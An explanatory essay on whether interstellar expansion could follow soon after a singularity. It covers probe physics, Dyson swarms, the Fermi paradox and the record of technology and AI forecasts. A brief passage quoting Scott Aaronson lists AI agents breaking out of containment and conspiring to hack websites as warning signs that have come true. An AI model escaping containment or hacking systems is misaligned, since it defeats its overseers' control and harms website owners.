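Lighter collectors would avoid most of the heat problem. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. If the finished collectors weighed a hundredth as much as in their calculation, 1 percent of Mercury would be enough. The machines could also mine asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are small and spread out. Heat therefore rules out dismantling the whole planet in 31 years, but not building a swarm within decades. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also estimates that building a swarm from Mercury would take decades, though it questions whether anyone could maintain a large one for long.

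Maintenance is difficult because the collectors would have to steer to avoid each other. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that a complete swarm with fully random orbits would destroy itself through collisions within about a year. A launch project would need the swarm only briefly, but the steering would have to work from the start.

### A settler that weighs 30 grams

In Armstrong and Sandberg's main design, the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. They chose this figure by comparison with living things. A small acorn, for example, weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would need 500 years to copy itself.

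The launcher stays at home, but the probe has to carry its own brakes. Fuel has mass, and slowing it down takes more fuel, so the launch mass rises exponentially with speed:

*m*₀/*m*₁ = exp[(*c*/*u*) artanh(*v*/*c*)]

Here *m*₀ is the probe's mass at launch, *m*₁ is the mass left after braking, *v* is the travel speed, *u* is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust and *c* is the speed of light. The assumed fission rocket's exhaust leaves at about 4 percent of light speed, so stopping a 30-gram replicator from 50 percent of light speed requires a 31-tonne probe, about a million times the replicator's mass.

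| Rocket for braking | Travel speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 percent | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The number of reachable galaxies depends on the probes' speed because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Beyond a certain distance, galaxies recede too fast for a probe ever to catch up. That distance, measured to where the galaxies are now, is about 4 billion light-years for the slowest of these probes and 13 billion for the fastest.

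Armstrong and Sandberg name the rocket's efficiency as one of the two weakest points of their design. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, the launch mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 9,600 tonnes. A chain reaction needs at least a few hundred grams of uranium, so it is unclear how the engine would keep running as the probe shrank to 30 grams. But they leave out some options that would help, such as a magnetic sail that brakes against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

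Dust is the other weak point. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade, which is the most that the probe is supposed to survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

*R* = e^(*dA*ρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant galaxies, *R* is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. If there were ten times as much dust, *R* would be 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy.

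The result is equally sensitive to the probe's shape. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a cross-section of one square centimetre during the flight. A 35-tonne probe that narrow would be more than 18 kilometres long, even if it were solid uranium. A thicker probe would need a shield, and they mention that a light one could fly ahead and break up the dust.

Space inside the Milky Way is much dustier than the space between galaxies, so launching directly from the Sun to other galaxies might not work. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest adding staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy. A kiloparsec is about 3,300 light-years, so reaching them would take thousands of years. That delay is small on the timescale of the universe, but it would push any launch from those points far beyond this century.

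### What takes six hours

The six hours in the title are the time a complete Dyson swarm would need to collect the energy for launching all the fusion probes. The 1.52 billion probes, two for each galaxy, would have a combined kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. If the swarm turns a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts into usable power, and the launchers transfer half of that to the probes, collecting the energy takes 21,600 seconds. This excludes the 31 years for building the swarm, the time to build the probes and launchers, and the journeys themselves, which would take millions or billions of years.

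A swarm that captured only 1 percent of the Sun's output could still power the launches, but it would take 25 days instead of six hours. The replicator's mass matters more. If it weighed 500 tonnes, a full swarm would need between 938 and 11,400 years to power launches to every reachable galaxy, depending on the rocket. Sending two of the heavy fission probes to a single galaxy would take about four minutes of the swarm's output.

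Armstrong and Sandberg leave the launcher's design open. They mention coilguns, which accelerate an object with a row of electromagnets, and laser or particle beams. A coilgun that accelerated the probe at a million times Earth's gravity would still have to be about 1.4 million kilometres long, nearly four times the distance to the Moon, to bring the probe to half the speed of light.

The steps of the plan have very different levels of support:

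| Step | Status | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power in space | Demonstrated | Spacecraft have used it for decades |
| Compact storage of the replicator's plans | Demonstrated on a small scale | Researchers have stored data in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram |
| Launching rock from Mercury | Consistent with known physics but unbuilt | Heat limits the rate |
| Dyson swarm | Consistent with known physics but unbuilt | Needs constant steering |
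| Mining and manufacturing without people | Assumed | Follows from the assumption that machines can do every task |
| 30-gram replicator | Assumed | Seeds build large structures, but from soil, water and air on Earth |
| Launch at 50 to 99 percent of light speed | Consistent with known physics but unbuilt | No launcher of this kind exists |
| Braking by rocket | Consistent with known physics but unbuilt | The efficiency is assumed |
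| Surviving dust | Assumed | Very sensitive to dust density and probe shape |
| Working after millions of years in space | Assumed | The oldest working spacecraft are about 50 years old |

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the plan as a whole is robust because most steps have alternatives. This is convincing for the power source and the brakes, but less so for the replicator, because every version of the plan needs a machine that can land on an asteroid or planet and build an industry there.

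### Self-replicating machines and laser sails in 2026

Experts disagree about how close self-replicating probes are. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication a near-term capability that may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he expects to become practical within half a century. The metallurgist Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, agrees that physics does not forbid these probes but thinks most discussions skip the hardest part, turning raw rock into precise components.

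Factories on Earth concentrate ore using gravity and water, both of which are scarce on an asteroid. They melt metal in furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and making the linings takes another furnace. A NASA study in 1980 assumed that a self-copying factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts and would receive the rest from Earth. Marinko objects that the missing parts, such as computer chips, sensors and precision bearings, are the hardest to make. If a probe could make 96 percent of its own mass, it would have to carry the remaining 4 percent for each copy. For ten copies, those parts would take up 40 percent of its mass, and none of the copies could build another.

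Readers of Marinko's essay replied that some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, that others contain carbon compounds, and that a spinning factory could supply artificial gravity. These are reasonable answers to some of the problems, but they don't explain how to make chips. Marinko hasn't shown that a small self-copying factory is impossible. He asks for a worked-out sequence of processes and knows of no study that provides one. An industrial explosion on Earth would not show that such a factory is possible, because Binder's economy has 398 sectors that supply each other, while a probe has to fit the equivalent into one spacecraft.

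Laser sails are further along, but they are meant for a different problem, sending very small probes. In 2016, the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to push gram-sized probes to 20 percent of light speed with a 100-gigawatt laser array. He pledged $100 million, but according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, far less was spent and the project is on hold. Kelvin Long, a physicist on the project, thought a launch was probably 30 or 40 years away. The price of laser power would have to fall from about $100 per watt to between 1 and 5 cents.

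In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, Benford (2026) defends the Starshot project, which he worked on. He says it resolved most of the main problems conceptually, though experiments still have to confirm the solutions. He also acknowledges that the laser array is about five orders of magnitude beyond what engineers can build today.

Recent lightsail experiments are still very small. *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (Norder, Keşkekler and Norte, November 2026) reports using a laser to push a mirror two millimetres wide and 200 nanometres thick. The mirror moved 1.75 micrometres, about 10,000 times as far as similar mirrors in earlier tests. The light was about 3 percent as intense as Starshot would need. Simulations suggested that a temperature difference of 8 °C was enough to buckle the mirror, and the problem would be worse in space, where no air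 cools it. In December 2025, a team from Cornell University released small sails with chip-sized satellites from the International Space Station, according to Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*. The release tested how the sails unfold and did not test laser propulsion.

A Starshot probe would fly past its target without stopping. Universe Today's *Laser-Swarm Science at the Proxima Centauri System* describes a newer proposal for a swarm of tiny spacecraft that would do the same. A successful flyby would demonstrate fast launch, but not braking or self-replication. AI and automated factories might shorten Long's estimate of 30 to 40 years for a flyby probe by a factor of three or four, to about ten years. Wissner-Gross's forecast involves self-replicating, near-light-speed probes, for which there is no comparable engineering estimate to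 shorten.

### Launch, arrival and settlement

Forecasts of interstellar expansion often merge the dates of the first launch, the first arrival at another star and the settlement of the galaxy, though these can be far apart. For example, the nonprofit Fermi Explorer plans to launch a one-kilogram payload towards Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, by the end of 2029. According to Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026), the craft would leave the solar system around 2043 and then coast for more than 70,000 years.

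An AI system found the planned route in about a week. It proposed repeated close passes of the Sun, where the solar panels get more light and each burst of thrust adds more energy. This may allow an earlier launch and make the mission cheaper, but the craft would still travel at only 23.6 kilometres per second. The project's president, Philip Johnston, told GeekWire that he doesn't expect the craft to be humanity's first visitor to Alpha Centauri. Any probe travelling at 20 percent of light speed would overtake it, even if the probe left tens of thousands of years later.

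| Speed | Time to the nearest star | Time to the far side of the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi Explorer | more than 70,000 years | about 950 million years |
| 20 percent of light speed | 21 years | 375,000 years |
| 50 percent | 8.5 years | 150,000 years |
| 80 percent | 5.3 years | 94,000 years |
| 99 percent | 4.3 years | 76,000 years |

Better engineering can shorten the trip to the nearest star from 70,000 years to a little over four. Once the trip is that short, faster research can only make the launch happen sooner. News of the arrival would take another 4.2 years to reach Earth.

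The first launch could come before a Dyson swarm is built. Launching one of the 35-tonne fission probes would take about as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half. After five doublings of energy use, it would take less than three weeks' worth at the new rate. A growing industry on Earth could therefore power a few launches if it had a suitable launcher and a working probe.

Settling the galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years. Armstrong and Sandberg would save time by sending probes directly to distant targets instead of having each colony settle its neighbours. But a probe travelling at 99 percent of light speed would need about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. It would then have to build its own swarm and launch a second wave to the stars there. If a singularity happened in 2030 and the first probe left the same day, most of the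 Milky Way would still be untouched in the year 20,000.

### Is the silent sky evidence against it?

If expansion is feasible, another civilization might have done it already. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and most Earth-like planets are older than Earth, yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, a puzzle called the Fermi paradox. Marinko suggests the explanation may be that replication is harder than people think.

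Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should count. Let *F* be the claim that interstellar expansion is feasible, and let *S* be the silence. Then

P(*F* | *S*)/P(not *F* | *S*) = [P(*F*)/P(not *F*)] × [P(*S* | *F*)/P(*S* | not *F*)]

If expansion is not feasible, we should expect silence, so P(*S* | not *F*) is close to 1. If expansion is feasible, silence requires that nobody has expanded near enough for us to notice. Suppose expanding civilizations arise independently, and let *n* be the average number that we should have noticed by now. The chance of there being none is then e^(−*n*).

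The table starts from a 50 percent chance that expansion is feasible.

| Expected number *n*, if expansion is feasible | Chance of silence, if expansion is feasible | Chance that expansion is feasible, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 | 37 percent | 27 percent |
| 10 | 0.005 percent | 0.005 percent |
| 0.01 or 10, equally likely | 50 percent | 33 percent |

Silence is very strong evidence against feasibility if civilizations are common and tend to expand, but almost no evidence if they are rare. For someone who doesn't know which is true, shown in the last row, silence lowers the chance that expansion is feasible only from 50 to 33 percent. But if expansion is feasible, the chance that expanding civilizations are common falls from 50 percent to less than 0.01 percent.

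Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder by including other galaxies. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. If they had left five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed, they could have come from 388 million. In *Silence in the sky* (2013), an Oxford University press release, Sandberg says this makes Fermi's question tougher "by a factor of billions". The paper's figures suggest a factor of hundreds of millions, which hardly weakens the point. If probes could have come from 388 million galaxies and none did, expanding civilizations probably arise in fewer than one galaxy in 130 million.

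The usual reply, that advanced civilizations might not want to expand, explains why we see no sign of them only if nearly every group in every civilization lacks interest. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a small group within one civilization would be enough to start expanding, for example people fleeing oppression. A civilization with no interest in other galaxies might also send probes to stop rivals from taking them.

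### Why an empty galaxy may not be surprising

Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox comes partly from false precision. People often estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying single best guesses for factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of planets where life begins. This hides enormous uncertainty, especially about how often life begins.

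The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its middle value of 0.1, a star has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and an empty one would be almost impossible. But if the factors vary over their full ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100 because a few very crowded galaxies raise it.

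With more realistic ranges, and after taking the silence into account, they put the chance that humanity is alone at 53 to 99.6 percent for the galaxy and 39 to 85 percent for the observable universe. These figures depend on rough guesses about the origin of life, for which Earth is the only known case. A more reliable conclusion is that the silence is only weak evidence about whether interstellar travel works, because anyone uncertain about how often life begins should already have given a silent sky a substantial probability.

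### Grabby aliens

In 2021, Robin Hanson and three co-authors treated the lack of visible alien civilizations as evidence about how fast civilizations expand. In their model, "grabby" civilizations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them rises steeply, in proportion to elapsed time raised to the power of the number of steps. Planets around small stars can last for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and his colleagues explain why humanity is so early by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and that young civilizations like ours can only appear before that happens.

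"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. On this account, we don't see them because they expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, if a civilization started a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light, observers here could see it coming for a billion years. At 99 percent of light speed, they could see it for only about 10 million years before it arrived.

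The model assumes that some civilizations expand, so it doesn't show that fast expansion is feasible. It also depends on humanity having appeared early. If planets around small stars are poor places for complex life, the timing of our appearance is less unusual, and no deadline is needed to explain it. But the model does show that very fast expansion is compatible with our seeing no sign of other civilizations, as long as those that attempt it are rare and far away.

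### Searches for Dyson swarms

A Dyson swarm would be detectable because its collectors give off waste heat as infrared light. Searches with infrared space telescopes found none before this decade, and Ellery reports that astronomers have seen no galaxy with swarms around all its stars.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and announced seven candidates in 2024. All were small red stars that gave off more infrared light than expected, as they would if collectors were capturing 7 to 17 percent of their light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined these stars and three similar ones. The stars themselves looked normal, and those with detailed spectra showed no sign of being young, though stars with large amounts of warm dust usually are.

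One possible explanation was that a distant galaxy lay behind each star. The infrared survey used in the search produced blurred images, so a star and a galaxy close together in the sky looked like one object. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies of the right kind are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven candidates.

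The James Webb Space Telescope took sharper images of two of the seven stars in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (*Project Hephaistos*, 2026) found a background galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star and traced the extra infrared light to the galaxies. They also cite evidence that the infrared light is slightly off-centre for most of the seven. The other five do not yet have equally sharp images, but background galaxies are now a more likely explanation than alien collectors.

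The search covered only about 0.002 percent of the galaxy's stars and could place only weak limits on swarms that capture a small part of a star's light. Old swarms might also be gone. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that collectors without working guidance would eventually grind each other down, so a civilization that built a swarm for one round of launches might leave little for astronomers to find.

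Small probes would be even harder to notice. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically searched the solar system for tiny devices. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) finds no strong evidence of technology in the three known objects that have entered the solar system from outside. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that civilizations may expand quietly by sending small probes to study selected planets. This is possible, but it explains why we have found no sign of other civilizations only if none of them expands more visibly.

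Given these gaps, Wissner-Gross's idea that aliens may have to contact humanity within ten years is still possible, but only if they are already within five light-years of Earth. From farther away, they could not see an event on Earth and send a reply that arrives within ten years.

### How often and how fast

Astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations, which limits how many could have expanded but gives almost no information about how long they took to prepare. Suppose one civilization launches probes ten years after it builds superintelligent machines, and another takes a million years. If both built their machines two billion years ago, the extra delay is only about 0.05 percent of the time since then, so the two would look almost the same from Earth.

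We can't tell from the sky whether interstellar expansion could begin within a decade of a singularity. Dyson swarms around many stars would have shown that expansion is possible, but not how soon after a singularity it could begin, and their absence doesn't rule out a start within a decade. The preparation time depends on replicators, launchers and brakes, which engineers can learn about only by designing and testing them.

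## How have earlier extreme forecasts fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

Volunteers and researchers have scored several long lists of twentieth-century predictions about technology and found that the forecasters were right between a quarter and half of the time. Many of the wrong predictions expected too much progress in transport, energy and space travel. In 2026, some forecasts about AI were too cautious, and progress overtook them within weeks or months.

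### Scored predictions

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong recruited nine volunteers to judge the 172 predictions for 2009. According to his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), 42 percent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". In a second group of volunteers, 30 percent of verdicts were true or weakly true and 57 percent were false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as right in one tally and 127 of 147 in another.

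The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the judges rated 24 percent at least weakly true and 67 percent at least weakly false.

Kurzweil is famous for his forecasts, so he may not be typical. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about the future but were famous for something else, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from their nonfiction, and Arb searched about a third of that nonfiction.

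The last column of the table leaves out predictions that the judges could not decide.

| Forecaster | Predicting | Predictions | Judges | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 172 | Nine volunteers | 48 percent |
| Kurzweil | 2009 | Same list | Second group | 34 percent |
| Kurzweil | 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 26 percent |
| Asimov | At least 30 years ahead | 66 | Arb Research | 44 percent |
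| Clarke | At least 30 years ahead | 325 | Arb Research | 47 percent |
| Heinlein | At least 30 years ahead | 67 | Arb Research | 32 percent |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how surprising it was when the author made it. Of the difficult predictions it could judge, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only uncrewed craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He wrongly expected that ground vehicles would increasingly hover. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

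Karnofsky considers this record good enough to take long-range forecasting seriously. He has a stake in that conclusion because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he picked the three writers before anyone had scored their predictions.

Hit rates are hard to interpret because they depend on how safe the predictions were. Kurzweil predicted that cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One judge marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one hit out of two for an idea that failed. The predictions also depend on each other. If computers improve faster than expected, dozens of predictions about them come true together, so 172 predictions provide much less evidence than 172 independent ones would.

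A hit rate also can't be used as the probability of a singularity, because none of these lists includes a comparable event that has already happened or failed to happen. The scores are more useful for showing where a forecaster's method works. A reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. If that is right, Kurzweil's record is stronger evidence against forecasts of new factories and spacecraft than against forecasts of better AI.

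### Forecasts that ran too far ahead

*The Perils of Prediction*, a chapter of the book *Future Hype*, describes a 1950 vision of the year 2000 that greatly overestimated progress in transport and greatly underestimated it in computing. People would travel by rocket plane, and family helicopters would be common, but electronics would still run on vacuum tubes and machines would take their instructions from holes in a roll of paper.

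The mistake about transport was understandable, because top speed had doubled about every seven years between 1903, when the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 50 kilometres an hour, and 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 39,900. If that trend had continued, people would now be travelling at about 1 percent of the speed of light, but no crew has gone much faster than Apollo 10. Top speed in 1969 was still far below the limit set by the speed of light. The main obstacle was cost, because the fuel a rocket needs rises exponentially with its speed, and nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for it. Weak demand also held back faster aeroplanes. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, its sonic boom restricted its routes, and most travellers preferred cheaper tickets.

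In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill published a timetable in which the first space colony could house 10,000 people by 1988 and a single colony could house up to 20 million by 2008. The capacity of a colony would have doubled eleven times in 20 years, or about once every 22 months. Today about ten people are usually in orbit. O'Neill's designs broke no physical law, but they depended on cheap launches. NASA had hoped to fly the Space Shuttle dozens of times a year for around $10 million a flight, but the Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years at an average cost of roughly $1.5 billion. The colonists were supposed to earn money by building solar power stations in orbit, but Earth had cheaper sources of electricity.

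Nanotechnology has also taken longer than its early supporters expected. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, and forty years later nobody has made a general-purpose one. Kurzweil predicted that computer circuits made from three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be common by 2019. Researchers have made nanotube circuits, but manufacturers had little reason to switch because placing billions of tubes precisely is difficult and silicon chips kept improving.

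Some of Kurzweil's predictions failed for reasons other than engineering. For example, he predicted that most meetings would be remote by 2019. The technology was ready, but people preferred to meet in person until the 2020 pandemic.

Early AI forecasts were also too optimistic. In 1965, I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion and judged it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. The same year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

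### Forecasts that were too cautious

Clarke collected mistakes of the opposite kind in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He distinguished a "failure of nerve", in which an expert has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply, from a "failure of imagination", in which the crucial facts are still unknown.

One of his examples is a calculation by the chemist A. W. Bickerton in 1926. To escape Earth's gravity, an object must leave at 11.2 kilometres a second, which takes about 15,000 calories per gram. Nitroglycerine, one of the most powerful explosives, releases only about 1,500 calories per gram. Bickerton concluded that no explosive could lift even itself to the Moon. His numbers were right, but a rocket doesn't have to lift all its fuel that far. It burns most of the fuel early and expels it as exhaust, so many tonnes of fuel can send a small payload to the Moon.

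In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine". He did not know that uranium atoms could be split, which researchers discovered in late 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

Asimov made the same kind of mistake in fiction. According to the magazine Big Issue, his short story "Everest", in which nobody would ever climb the mountain, appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

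Such anecdotes are as selective as lists of failed prophecies, because they leave out the experts who were right to dismiss an idea, such as perpetual-motion machines. A better test is to ask a large group the same question in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its regular panel of AI experts, successful forecasters ("superforecasters") and members of the public. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the institute asked what time horizon AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with success in 80 percent of attempts instead of the usual 50 percent. The best result so far was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

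On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In less than three weeks, AI had made almost all the progress that the experts expected for the rest of the year. This is only one benchmark, but most of the forecasters were too cautious even though they had ample opportunity to study it.

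### Scott Aaronson in 2008 and 2026

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is an unusually clear case of an expert changing his mind, because he wrote down his reasons both times. Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) replies to Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by about 2045. Aaronson doubted it would come before 2045 "or even 2300". If forced to guess, he would have put human-level AI "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

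Aaronson's main argument was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would have to settle first. He had learned from mathematics that nobody can estimate how far away the solution to a hard problem is. In a comment under the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this was a reason to be unsure about the date, not to think it was far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because Aaronson's reasoning supported a wide range of dates but his guess covered only the late ones.

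In September 2026, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, he and other sceptics used to say they would start to worry once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and once AI solved major mathematical problems, even the million-dollar Millennium Problems. He now thought that "the wild prophecies have come true". In a passage that the economist Tabarrok (2026) reposted, he added that the singularity had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". For example, he still had to unload the dishwasher, but he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

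Two months later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic had released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, open since the late 1970s, and that OpenAI had released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for a square grid of numbers that look almost alike. Computers can work out the determinant quickly. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the grid. Both proofs come with a version that a computer can check.

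On the same day, three computer scientists posted a fast method for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points, and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on this problem.

According to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), Aaronson then wrote that the past week was much as he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for hard mathematical problems. These results refute the idea that AI would need centuries to do original research in mathematics. The main gap is evidence from work that, unlike mathematics, needs laboratories or factories. The sceptics' old warning signs also concerned AI becoming powerful and dangerous, not industry doubling every year.

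### Vernor Vinge's window and *AI 2027*

In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. That window has four years left, so it is too early for a final judgment. AI is now superhuman at mathematics and some theoretical physics, which not long ago would have seemed an extreme forecast for 2026. But Vinge meant intelligence greater than ours in general, and he expected the human era to end soon after it arrived. The broad window made his forecast easier to meet, but it was still far bolder than Aaronson's 2008 guess.

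*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made a much more specific forecast, told as a story in short steps from mid-2025 onwards. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman in 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly worked at OpenAI and had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027* calls that scenario a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years it covered. That favourable review is by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

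The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but saw a better than even chance that it would take longer. They have revised their dates several times and have not always used the same milestone.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that matches people at most mental work | 2027 the most likely year, with later medians |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
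| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors of the update think 2027 is likely |

An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

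In August, the authors estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. They also admitted to some misses, such as the scenario's merger of China's AI projects, which had not happened.

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

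Most of their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These results agree partly because several use the same Anthropic data, so together they are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

The data are hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence to protect its trade secrets. On a similar measure, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October, and OpenAI, which published richer data on its own models, found only a small one in November. The three companies may differ, but a large change in forecasts that rests mainly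 on one company's hidden figures could easily reverse.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction, but he worries that some people are overreacting and says they should have seen much of this months earlier.

A central disagreement is whether AI research is enough like mathematics for AI to become good at it just as suddenly. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, describes both sides. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that it could, because AI research also rewards persistence and contains many easy discoveries. The technologist Ramez Naam points to OpenAI data in which AI could automate only short parts of the research process. Patel's comparison works better for ideas that researchers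 can test cheaply than for improvements that show up only after weeks or months of training.

### What panels of forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two steps. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

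- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave the event an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

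The definition explains some of the gap between these dates and 2027. A single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay AGI, while a superhuman AI researcher needs to master only one field. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, so most of the gap reflects real disagreement.

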